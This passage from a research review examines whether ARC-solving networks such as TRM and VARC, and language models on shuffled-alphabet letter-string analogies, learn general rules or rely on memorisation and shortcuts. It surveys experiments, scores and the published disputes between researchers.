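If TRM or HRM learned a separate procedure for every puzzle, training on other puzzles should make little difference. ARC Prize tested this by training HRM only on the evaluation puzzles' worked examples, without the 400 ARC training puzzles and 160 ConceptARC puzzles it normally also uses. Accuracy fell from 41% to 31%.

ARC Prize concludes that transfer between puzzles is limited and that most of the performance comes from "memorizing solutions" to the evaluation puzzles. These "solutions" must be procedures for solving the puzzles, since HRM never trained on the test answers. The experiment also doesn't eliminate transfer, because training on some of the 400 evaluation puzzles could still improve performance on others.

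Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, removed this remaining help from TRM. They used test-time training, in which the model trains on a test puzzle's own worked examples, answers the puzzle, and returns to its earlier state before the next one. TRM scored at most 19.63% with two attempts when it started from random weights, and at most 37.50% when it had first trained on ARC's 400 training puzzles.

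Nearly half of that score therefore depended on training with other puzzles, which is substantial transfer. However, McGovern points out that much of what TRM learns from training on many puzzles together could be about grid sizes and colours rather than the transformation rules.

### VARC and test-time training

VARC comes from Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, who treat each puzzle as a problem of turning one image into another. The network has 18 million weights. A program places the input grid on a 64-by-64 canvas, varying its size and position, and the network predicts the output's colours. Training minimises the average of

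D( yᵢ, f(xᵢ | T) )

over all puzzles T and their examples i, where f is the network, xᵢ and yᵢ are an input and its correct output, and D measures how far the predicted colours are from the correct ones. The 400 training puzzles share the weights in f, but each has its own embedding, again of 512 numbers. Hu and colleagues also added about 1,000 examples per puzzle from the RE-ARC generators.

VARC first trains on an evaluation puzzle when it has to solve it, starting with a random embedding for that puzzle. A program flips, rotates and recolours the worked examples to make extra variants, and training adjusts the embeddings and all 18 million weights. This takes about 70 seconds per puzzle on one graphics processor. VARC then predicts an answer from each of 510 views of the test grid and submits the two most common. It scored 54.5%, compared with 26.4% when test-time training started from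 an untrained network.

Earlier training on other puzzles therefore raised the score by about 28 points, but the gain depends on how long the network trains on the new puzzle. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck repeated the comparison without the RE-ARC examples. With about the original amount of test-time training, VARC scored 26.12% from scratch and at best 34.88% after training on ARC's own examples. With about 20 times as much test-time training, the best scores were 35.50% and 40.00%, so the advantage of earlier training shrank from 8.8 points to 4.5. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

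As with Yun and colleagues' shuffled-label control, a comparison between two starting points measures transfer only for a particular amount of further training.

### Fitting only the embedding

Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found that VARC hardly uses its embedding during ordinary test-time training. Fixing the embedding at zero or at random values reduced accuracy only slightly. This is the opposite of the TRM result, but it makes sense because all of VARC's weights train on a single puzzle. The weights can store the rule, and the network doesn't need an embedding to identify the puzzle.

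They froze the network and trained only the embedding's 512 numbers, about 0.003% of the model, to make the embedding matter. The tuned numbers can only draw on what the frozen weights can already do, as in Yun and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA2's embedding table.

In the first test, Deliège and colleagues gave VARC its own training puzzles again as if they were new. They fitted a new embedding to each puzzle and checked whether its original embedding was among the five closest to the new one. In the second test, they used a linear probe to read the puzzle's rule from its embedding. For ConceptARC, the probe classified each puzzle into one of 16 concepts.

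They also built two datasets with known rules, in which each grid is ten by ten cells and has one coloured cell. In LUCD, a rule combines up to two of four changes: moving the cell left, moving it up, growing it into a cross, or growing it in all directions. In Moves, a rule shifts the cell by up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically. LUCD has 15 possible rules and Moves has 121.

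| Test | Chance | All weights trained | Only embedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: original embedding among the closest five | 1.3% | 6.5% | 86.25% |
| ConceptARC: original embedding among the closest five | 3.1% | 69.4% | 98.8% |
| ConceptARC: probe names the concept | 6.2% | 21.3% | 60.6% |
| LUCD: probe names the rule | 6.7% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Moves: probe's error in cells (lower is better) | not given | 2.94 | 2.12 |

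Training only the embedding gives better results in every row. Deliège and colleagues write that the ordinary method barely beats chance, which is fair for ARC and LUCD but not for ConceptARC, where the method recovers 69.4% of the original embeddings.

The error of 2.12 cells on Moves is only a modest improvement on always guessing "no movement", which would give an error of about 3.16 cells if errors are averaged over the two directions. But Deliège and colleagues built that probe from the embeddings VARC learned in its main training. When they used embeddings fitted with the weights frozen, the error fell to 0.44 cells, so the fitted embeddings record the size of the move quite precisely.

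These tests are good evidence that a fitted embedding identifies the rule, at least when the rule is familiar. Even LUCD's perfect score is on new puzzles that follow the 15 rules from training, so a lookup table could do equally well if it could reliably find the right entry. Deliège and colleagues similarly acknowledge that memorisation alone might be enough to recover an original embedding in the first test.

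### New puzzles and other datasets

Unfamiliar puzzles are a harder test for a model that looks up a learned code for each puzzle. Deliège and colleagues took a VARC model trained on ARC and tested it on ARC's evaluation puzzles, ConceptARC and Mini-ARC, a set of similar puzzles on five-by-five grids. They used ordinary test-time training, embedding-only training, and a two-step method that fits the embedding first and then the weights. The scores allow two attempts.

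| Puzzles | All weights trained | Only embedding trained | Embedding, then weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC evaluation | 53.8% | 17.2% | 55.2% |
| ConceptARC | 32.5% | 14.4% | 37.5% |
| Mini-ARC | 62.4% | 34.9% | 71.1% |

VARC solved more than a third of Mini-ARC by adjusting only 512 numbers. The rest of its weights were frozen after training only on ARC puzzles, so the result shows transfer between datasets. It's less clear how much VARC transferred to new rules. Deliège and colleagues found at least one ARC evaluation puzzle that exactly duplicates a training puzzle, and they note that others in all three datasets may be similar to ones VARC had trained on.

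The ConceptARC result also suggests that some of the fitted embeddings capture a rule only partly. Each ConceptARC puzzle has three test grids, and all three must be right for the puzzle to count as solved. With only the embedding trained, VARC got 33.3% of the grids right but solved 14.4% of the puzzles. The two scores would be equal if every embedding worked on either all three grids or none. If success on one grid were independent of success on the others, VARC would solve only about 3.7% of the puzzles (0.333³). The actual score is between these, so VARC often solved one or two grids of a puzzle and failed the rest. It may have found a shortcut that works on some grids, or found the rule but made mistakes in applying it.

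TRM did much worse when only its embeddings could change. McGovern started with a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1, fitted new embeddings to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and scored near zero. Training all the weights worked better. But this isn't a fair comparison with VARC, because ARC-AGI-2 is much harder. TRM scored only 7.8% on it in Jolicoeur-Martineau's original test and 10% in McGovern's replication.

VARC solves more than half of ARC's evaluation puzzles with full test-time training, but it also failed on some very simple rules. With its weights frozen after training on ARC, it could use only the operations it already had. It solved 67.3% of the LUCD puzzles and only 19.8% of the Moves puzzles, which require shifting one cell by a given distance. It could solve both sets completely when all its weights were trained on the new puzzles, so the grids weren't too difficult.

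### Interpolation and extrapolation in Moves

Deliège and colleagues next trained VARC on Moves itself, leaving out some of the 121 rules. They then froze the weights and fitted embeddings to puzzles that used the omitted rules.

In one experiment, the training set combined a move of one cell right only with moves of three cells up or three cells down. The network could still combine one right with other vertical moves inside the range of its training set, but it failed on moves outside that range. Deliège and colleagues call success inside the range interpolation and success outside it extrapolation.

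VARC must have learned something about horizontal and vertical moves that it could reuse in new combinations, because a lookup table with one entry per training rule couldn't have solved the missing rules inside the range. The embeddings are consistent with this. After the network had trained on all 121 rules, a two-dimensional map of their embeddings formed an almost regular grid, with the horizontal and vertical distances in order. The embedding for "three right, two up" was usually close to the ones for "three right" and "two up".

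The network needed to see each part in more than one combination. It usually solved a missing rule if it had trained on at least two others with the same horizontal move and at least two with the same vertical move. To solve "two right, three down", for example, it might train on "two right, one up", "two right, four down", "one left, three down" and "four right, three down". When Deliège and colleagues chose 33 training rules so that each horizontal and vertical move appeared three times, the network solved almost all of the other 88. It did worse with 30 rules chosen at random, because some moves appeared only once.

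After training on purely horizontal and purely vertical moves, the network had learned every distance in every direction, but it couldn't combine two moves because its training included no combinations.

The network also couldn't add distances. After learning to move one right and three right, it couldn't move four right. Deliège and colleagues searched for an embedding that would produce this move but found none. They suspect that the limit lies in the frozen weights, which had never learned to add distances. VARC seems to have learned each distance as a separate operation rather than learning "move right" as a step it could repeat.

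"Interpolation" is also a slightly misleading word here, because VARC mostly recombined known moves. Its success depended on having trained on the same horizontal and vertical moves in other combinations. If it had trained only on moves of one right and three right, it would probably fail at two right, even though that distance lies between them. Barrett and colleagues' networks showed a similar pattern on Raven-style matrices, where their accuracy fell much less on new pairings of familiar rules than on rules about an attribute held out of training.

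### Finding a rule without being able to apply it

In another experiment, the network trained on 49 moves without a colour change and eight colour changes without a move. The test puzzles required both at once.

With its weights frozen, the network solved none of the test puzzles. Yet among the training puzzles with colour changes, the one whose embedding was closest to the fitted embedding was always the correct component, and among those with moves, the closest was correct 99.5% of the time. With all the weights trained, the network solved about 99.95% of the test puzzles, but the closest embedding matched the correct colour only 13.3% of the time, about as often as chance, and the correct move 40% of the time.

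Deliège and colleagues conclude that the network found the rule but couldn't execute it. If so, a network can learn a good deal and still score zero, or score nearly perfectly with an embedding that contains almost no information about the rule.

The embeddings contain information about both the move and the colour, but this doesn't show that they represent the instruction to do both. Fitting an embedding means reducing the error on the worked examples. If the network can move or recolour but not do both, the best available embedding may be a compromise that also lies close to both components. The evidence would be stronger if a network that had learned to combine other moves and colours could solve the puzzle with the same embedding.

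### A lookup table or a space of rules?

VARC trained on 33 rules from Moves and solved almost all of the other 88 with its weights frozen, so it had learned reusable parts of rules rather than a simple lookup table. But it couldn't add two distances or combine a move with a colour change unless training had included such combinations.

The same may be true of VARC on ARC, but the evidence is weaker because nobody has a complete list of the rules behind ARC's puzzles. If VARC retrieved whole procedures from its training puzzles, it should do best on test puzzles that closely resemble ones it had solved. Deliège and colleagues found that VARC did do best on the tenth of evaluation puzzles closest to its training puzzles, and that it usually failed on the most distant ones. For most puzzles, however, the distance to the nearest training puzzle didn't reliably predict success. This is some evidence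 against a simple lookup, though the distance between two puzzles' embeddings may be a poor measure of how similar the puzzles' rules are.

Most of VARC's success on ARC also requires changes to the network itself. Fitting the embedding alone solved 17.2% of the evaluation puzzles, and then training the weights raised this to 55.2%. For the remaining puzzles, VARC may have lacked a necessary operation, or it may have had the right operations but needed more training to apply them accurately. The two-step method doesn't distinguish these cases.

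A lookup table is a more plausible description of TRM, which has so many embeddings and scored near zero when McGovern fitted only new embeddings. McGovern also found that TRM's embeddings for variants of the same puzzle were about as far apart as those for different puzzles. If the embeddings formed a well-organised space of rules, we would expect at least the recoloured versions of a puzzle to be close together. But TRM's best score nearly doubled when it trained on other puzzles first, so it can't be storing a completely separate procedure for each one. An experiment like Moves, with some rules held out and the network frozen, would show whether TRM can also recombine parts of the rules it has learned.

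## Letter-string analogies with unfamiliar alphabets

Deliège and colleagues tested VARC on unfamiliar rules in familiar grids. Letter-string analogies can test familiar rules in an unfamiliar alphabet, because an experimenter can reorder the letters without changing the rules. Reordering should cause errors in a model that has only memorised that m follows l, but not in one that has learned to take the next letter.

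These experiments used models that had not been finetuned on letter strings, so the results don't measure how well finetuning gains carry over. But they show how changing a problem's surface form can test whether a model applies the underlying rule, and the debate that followed shows how such a test can mislead.

### GPT-3 against students

When a b c changes to a b d, the researchers count only p q r t as the correct answer for p q r s. They acknowledge that p q r d also fits the example, because it replaces the last letter with d.

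Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a set of these puzzles from six kinds of change.

| Change | Example | Does the answer need a letter missing from the string? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | Yes |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | Yes |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | Yes |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | Yes |
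| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | No |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | No |

In the simplest puzzles, the second string looks like the first but uses different letters. Harder ones also reverse it, double its letters, turn it into numbers or combine up to three such complications.

Webb and colleagues gave the puzzles to 57 students and to a version of GPT-3 from late 2022. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had got half the puzzles right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. The types of puzzle that were harder for the students also tended to be harder for GPT-3. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

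### Shuffling the alphabet

Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in its training text. They put the alphabet in a random order and printed it above each puzzle. (This is not the Hodel who wrote the RE-ARC generators.)

The new order began with x y l k w b f z t n and ended with p d i c s e.

Suppose that in an unfamiliar alphabet, n comes right after t and s comes right after c. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what should p d i c change to? The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so the answer is p d i s.

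| What the solver does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Takes the next letter in the printed alphabet | p d i s |
| Takes the next letter in the ordinary alphabet | p d i d |
| Replaces the last letter with n | p d i n |
| Has the right rule but goes one place too far | p d i e |

Hodel and West also made the puzzles harder by using steps of two letters instead of one. On these puzzles, 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 scored below 10% on the four kinds of change that require a letter not already in the string, but still did fairly well on removing repeated letters and sorting.

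This could mean that GPT-3 relied on the memorised alphabet whenever it had to supply a letter. But the two-letter steps lowered its scores on most types even in the ordinary alphabet, so the new order wasn't the only cause. Hodel and West also tested the shuffled alphabet with ordinary steps. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every type except predecessor, which they took as evidence that it could process the new alphabet. That threshold is low, since a model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 27% would meet it.

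In their first study, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets for each number. They wrote 420 simple puzzles for each number of moved letters, 420 for the ordinary alphabet, and 40 for two alphabets made of symbols. They tested 136 people, GPT-3, and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

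Their method came from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed testing models on "counterfactual" tasks. These tasks keep the procedure of a familiar task but change its usual conditions.

Across all alphabets, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell when letters changed places in the alphabet, and fell sharply again when the alphabet was made of symbols. But the symbol puzzles covered only the successor and predecessor changes, which may explain part of the second drop.

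Alphabets with only a few letters moved are a weak test of whether a model uses the new order. With two letters moved, only 28 of the 175 pairs of neighbouring letters were new, compared with 164 when 20 letters moved. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompt, b and u are swapped, but the string to change is i j k l. The answer is i j k m in both alphabets, so a model that ignored the new order would still get it right.

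The wrong answers are more direct evidence of a memorised order. Lewis and Mitchell read about 160 errors each from GPT-3 and GPT-4. In some, the model had used the ordinary alphabet instead of the printed one, a mistake very few people made. Lewis and Mitchell don't report how often the models made it, which would help to show how much of the drop it explains.

A new alphabet can lower people's accuracy too. When Lewis and Mitchell's later study added one of Webb and colleagues' complications, such as a reversed string, people's accuracy dropped substantially on the symbol versions. On the hardest puzzles, with three complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%. Neither score changed much from one alphabet to another, though scores this low leave little room for a drop.

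The later study also weakens the claim that GPT-3 outperformed people, because the comparison depends partly on which people take the test. GPT-3 scored about the same as it had in Webb and colleagues' study, but the new participants did better on the simple puzzles than the students in that study.

### Children, adults and four later models

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared 42 children aged seven to nine with 62 adults and four models from 2024. Each person and model solved five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in Greek and five in an invented list of symbols, with the same rules in all three. Each model completed the set about 55 times with slightly different letters.

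| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude-3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did at least as well as the children with the Latin alphabet, but all four did much worse than the children with symbols. A model's score with the Latin alphabet also poorly predicted how well it would transfer. Llama was 11 points ahead of Claude with the Latin alphabet and 19 points behind it with symbols.

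Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. All four models could repeat letters in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing their order. With symbols, they had trouble stepping backwards or taking two steps forwards. Similarly, Hodel and West found that GPT-3 did best when it didn't have to supply a new letter.

Another check tested whether models could name the letter one or two places before or after a given one. Claude did well in all three alphabets, although its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, but its analogy score fell by 22 points from Latin to Greek. So both models lost accuracy on analogies even where they could usually find the neighbouring letter.

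The comparison with people isn't exact. The children and adults saw Greek characters, while the models were given the letters' names (alpha, beta and so on), in an order they could already recite. The Greek puzzles therefore tested the models on a new format more than on an unknown alphabet. The models could also write at most ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps and might have cut off a few answers such as "kappa kappa mu mu".

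The symbol list in the paper is also inconsistent with the printed answers to three of the five puzzles. In the list, a question mark follows the opening brace, but the answers are correct only if an equals sign does. The list is probably misprinted, since adults could hardly have scored 89% with the wrong answer key.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. The models sometimes applied the change literally, as in p q r d, which people almost never did. These answers still follow a rule, and counting them as correct would raise Gemma's average over the three alphabets from 38% to 59% and GPT-4o's from 65% to 78%.

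### The reply: analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) answered Hodel and West and the first Lewis and Mitchell study in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They agree that GPT-4 does badly with a shuffled alphabet, but argue that, besides analogical reasoning, the altered puzzles require converting each letter into its position in the new list. That takes precise counting, which language models often get wrong, so a model could understand the analogy and still fail.

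To test this, they gave Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 that could write and run code. They didn't tell it to use code or mention that positions mattered. In one of their examples, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the model has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting from zero. This turned q a h v into 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m into 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 identified that the last letter moves two places, then ran more code to move f by the same amount, which gave the correct answer, k w b t.

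GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code, but when it could write and run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people who solved the same kinds of puzzle. When Webb and colleagues told the code-writing version not to run any code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but it still did worse than both people and GPT-4 with code.

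GPT-4 also had to say how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, with distances of up to two places in either direction. It was right 10.8% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five possible distances.

GPT-4's success with code is probably not due to memorised answers. Hodel and West had published their puzzles before the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended, so in the 2024 preprint of the reply, Webb and colleagues tried a second shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 with code did about as well on it as on the first.

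GPT-4 with code matched people on average, but the preprint's error tables show that it did poorly on some types of puzzle. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, or 58%. It solved 28 of the 30 that involved extending a sequence or taking a successor or predecessor in one-letter steps, but only 6 of the 20 sorting puzzles and none of the 20 that required fixing a sequence. In many of those errors, it followed a different rule that also fit the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting.

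GPT-4 also got nine of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a two-letter step. In those nine, it assumed the step was one letter instead of using code to measure it. This is good evidence for the counting explanation, because the same model usually succeeded when it measured the distance.

### Does the puzzle require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell reply that solving the b f z t puzzle doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. The solver only has to understand what "next" means and apply it to the printed list. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell intended letter-string puzzles as a test of general analogy-making and deliberately kept arithmetic out of them.

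They also checked whether the models could find neighbouring letters in a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly 99% to 100% of the time for pairs that the shuffling had changed, and the previous letter 93% to 100% of the time. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly only 76% to 85% of the time, so some of its errors on the analogies could have come from misreading the alphabet.

GPT-4's near-perfect score on this check seems to conflict with the 10.8% that Webb and colleagues found. They used different versions of GPT-4, and some of the distances were two places, which may partly explain the gap. The two checks also measure different steps of the puzzle. To solve b f z t, a model first has to notice that n comes straight after t, then find the letter after c. Lewis and Mitchell tested the second step by naming the relation and asking for the letter. Webb and colleagues tested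 something closer to the first step by giving two letters and asking how they were related.

Lewis and Mitchell's argument is more convincing for one-letter steps. A solver discovers the rule by noticing that the change from t to n is a move to the next letter. If GPT-4 couldn't do that, it was failing at part of the analogy, even if poor counting was the cause. The counting explanation is stronger for two-letter steps, because a solver has to work out how far apart letters are as well as recognise which ones are adjacent.

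Besides counting for the model, running code turns an unfamiliar string of letters into a number sequence of a kind common in training text. GPT-4's success is therefore compatible with the suspicion that it reasons well mainly about familiar material. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without being told. This is a fair defence of GPT-4 and its code tool as a combined system, but it is less relevant to how GPT-4 solves puzzles in the ordinary alphabet without the tool.

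Lewis and Mitchell also found a drop in accuracy that counting doesn't explain. They used number puzzles that Webb and colleagues had modelled on Raven's matrices, with the gap always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine trials of a simple check. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't always cause trouble. Moving the gap seems trivial to people, but it may add a difficulty for language models, since they mostly learn to continue a text from its end.

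The success with code shows that a model can score low on a shuffled alphabet even when it can work out the rule. GPT-4 went from about 22% to roughly human accuracy without any hint about the rule. People's steady scores didn't rule this out, because a change that barely affects people can make the task much harder for a model.

But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was using a general rule in the ordinary alphabet. The model could have memorised that m follows l and also been good at spotting patterns in numbers. Models made some errors by falling back on the ordinary alphabet, which suggests that memorised order played some part.

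*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) looked for a general idea of "next" inside Llama-3.1 70B. The model was 98% accurate at finding the next or previous item in familiar lists but 62% on more abstract versions of the task, and its accuracy on letter strings fell as the alphabet moved further from its usual order. Its internal representation of "next" also differed between familiar lists and letter strings. This difference could explain the poor transfer, though the prompts for the two tasks also differed in other ways.

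### Newer models

All the models in the dispute date from 2022 to 2024 and are far behind today's. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. There seem to be no published results for frontier models from 2025 or 2026 on letter strings with shuffled alphabets or symbols. A review from May 2026, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's scores for GPT-3 to GPT-4.

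*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) covers newer models, but only small ones and only with the ordinary alphabet. With two worked examples in the prompt, Qwen 3-4B and a Gemma model solved most successor puzzles. Predecessor puzzles were harder. Gemma always copied the unchanged last letter but got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time.

Frontier models now usually reason at length before answering and can run code, so they would probably do well on the shuffled alphabets. An experimenter would also have to test them without code and examine their wrong answers to learn whether they had a general rule for "next".

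## Checking whether a correct answer came from the intended rule

A correct grid looks the same whichever rule produced it, so researchers have begun to ask models for their rules as well. At first, the rules were secondary. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave simple ConceptARC puzzles to GPT-4V, an early model that could read pictures. It often described a rule along with its output grid, but they scored only the grid, whether or not the rule was correct.

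That choice mattered little at the time, because GPT-4 was far less accurate than people. Given ConceptARC's 480 test grids as text and three guesses at each, it solved only 33%, while people solved 91%. Later models caught up with people, so researchers asked whether the models had found the same rules. The researchers didn't finetune the language models they tested, but several of those models had probably trained on public ARC puzzles, so their high scores raise the same doubt as a finetuned model's.

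### Asking for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, for both a grid and a written rule. Each model had one attempt at each of the 480 test grids. The team then read the rules and sorted them into intended, unintended and incorrect ones. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the worked examples. An unintended rule fits all of them but uses a pattern that the puzzle's designers didn't have in mind, which makes it a shortcut for a single puzzle rather than a whole dataset.

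In one puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the output is the colour of the middle cell. In the text version, the colours are digits from 0 to 9. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fit the worked examples and gave the right answer on the test line. Both rules give 5 for the line 3, 5, 8, but for 5, 3, 8 the intended rule gives 3 and Claude's gives 5.

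Other unintended rules are harder to catch. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by choosing the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. Shapes partly covered by others tend to have gaps, and this rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. A puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes had only two plausible outputs, so o3's rule could ignore orientation and still be right about half the time.

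The table covers runs in which the models used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The last column counts intended rules across all answers, right or wrong. Its text figures are calculated from percentages that Beger and colleagues report separately for correct and incorrect grids.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rules, all answers |
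|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 18.6% | 57.5% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| People, pictures | 73% | 7.3% | not known |

When given the tasks as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

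When o3 stated an intended rule for a text puzzle, its answer for the new grid was right about 96% of the time, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended rule. Both kinds of rule fit every worked example. Some of this gap may come from difficulty, since puzzles with an obvious intended rule probably have easier grids too.

Comparing the models by accuracy is also misleading. o3's accuracy on output grids was about 20 points higher than Claude's, yet the two stated the intended rule equally often. o3 gained more from unintended rules that happened to work. Claude stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong in 13% of its attempts, compared with 2% for o3. Some of Claude's failures were correct grids in the wrong format, and counting them as correct would have raised its score by about four points.

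### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model might solve a puzzle using one rule and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the model's own grid, and it did for 92% to 98% of the text answers they could assess. When the grid is wrong, a match is good evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because a rule is unlikely to match a particular wrong grid by accident. A match is weaker evidence when the grid is right. In the middle-cell puzzle, for example, both rules give the correct answer, so the match can't show which one Claude applied.

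The rules also changed from one run to the next. When the team ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the grids, although the overall percentages hardly changed. So a model doesn't seem to have one settled rule for each puzzle, and may state the intended rule on one attempt and a numerical pattern on the next. Some of the variation probably comes from how annotators classified the rules, since pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of rules in a separate check.

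### The comparison with people

The 7% figure for people is less certain than it looks, because another 18.8% of their correct answers came with no usable rule or with one too unclear to classify. Excluding those answers raises the figure to 9%. If all of them came from unintended or incorrect rules, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but a few of them probably did. People's rules come from Moskvichev and colleagues' earlier study, which didn't collect any for wrong answers.

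People saw pictures, in which colours have no numerical order. They might have noticed numerical patterns too if they had received rows of digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are arguing against the claim that high accuracy on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. Their results count against that claim, but are weaker evidence that people are less inclined than models to take shortcuts in general.

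LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, fill part of the gap by working backwards from wrong answers. They took more than 6,000 different wrong grids that people had produced for ARC puzzles. For each one, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers ran the edited programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. This method reproduced 49.1% of the wrong attempts.

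Many of these programs look like shortcuts. In one puzzle, the correct rule turns the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two worked examples but not the third. Among the attempts that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, 20.9% matched programs that fit some of the worked examples and 1.7% matched programs that fit all of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, a freely available language model, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%, on the 56 puzzles that people and all the tested models sometimes got wrong.

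People evidently also adopt incomplete rules, at least when they answer incorrectly. But the method searches only programs similar to the intended one, so it would probably miss a very different rule, such as sorting colours by number. A program that reproduces a person's wrong grid may also differ from the rule that person had in mind.

Beger and colleagues removed the numerical patterns from ARC's public evaluation puzzles by replacing the digits with symbols such as ! and ?. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 had learned patterns that hold only for the usual digits, but as with shuffled alphabets, the new symbols may have made the puzzles harder in some other way. GPT-5.2 kept more than 80% of its original accuracy, so it can't have needed the digits for most of the puzzles it solved.

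### Intended rules with wrong grids

With pictures, accuracy underestimated how often the models could state an intended rule. o3 stated one for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%, and the gap was wider for Gemini. When Beger and colleagues switched from text to pictures, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of puzzles for which it stated an intended rule fell by only 17.

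The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place. Signs of these visual errors appeared in 49% of o3's picture answers and 77% of Gemini's. Being able to run code raised o3's accuracy on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grids.

Stated rules could likewise help to explain why Nishat and colleagues' finetuned models did worse on larger grids.

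### Five uses of one rule

A model might state a rule correctly without being able to use it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) call this Potemkin understanding in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People who answer a test's questions correctly can usually do related things with the same concept, and tests written for people rely on this. If a model misunderstands concepts in ways people don't, its correct answers don't show that it can do those related things.

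PotARCin, a later study by Beger and colleagues, applies this idea to ARC. It tests five uses of each puzzle's rule, each in a new session. The table illustrates them with the puzzle in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row.

| Use | What the model has to do | In the grey-cell puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Colour every row correctly in hundreds of grids |
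| Classification | Judge whether each of five input–output pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair with a row of the wrong colour |
| Constrained generation | Make up a new pair | Arrange the grey cells in a new way and colour the rows to match |
| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing too much of it | Correct the wrong row |
| Inversion | Find an input that would produce a given output | Put a grey cell on the left for each red row |

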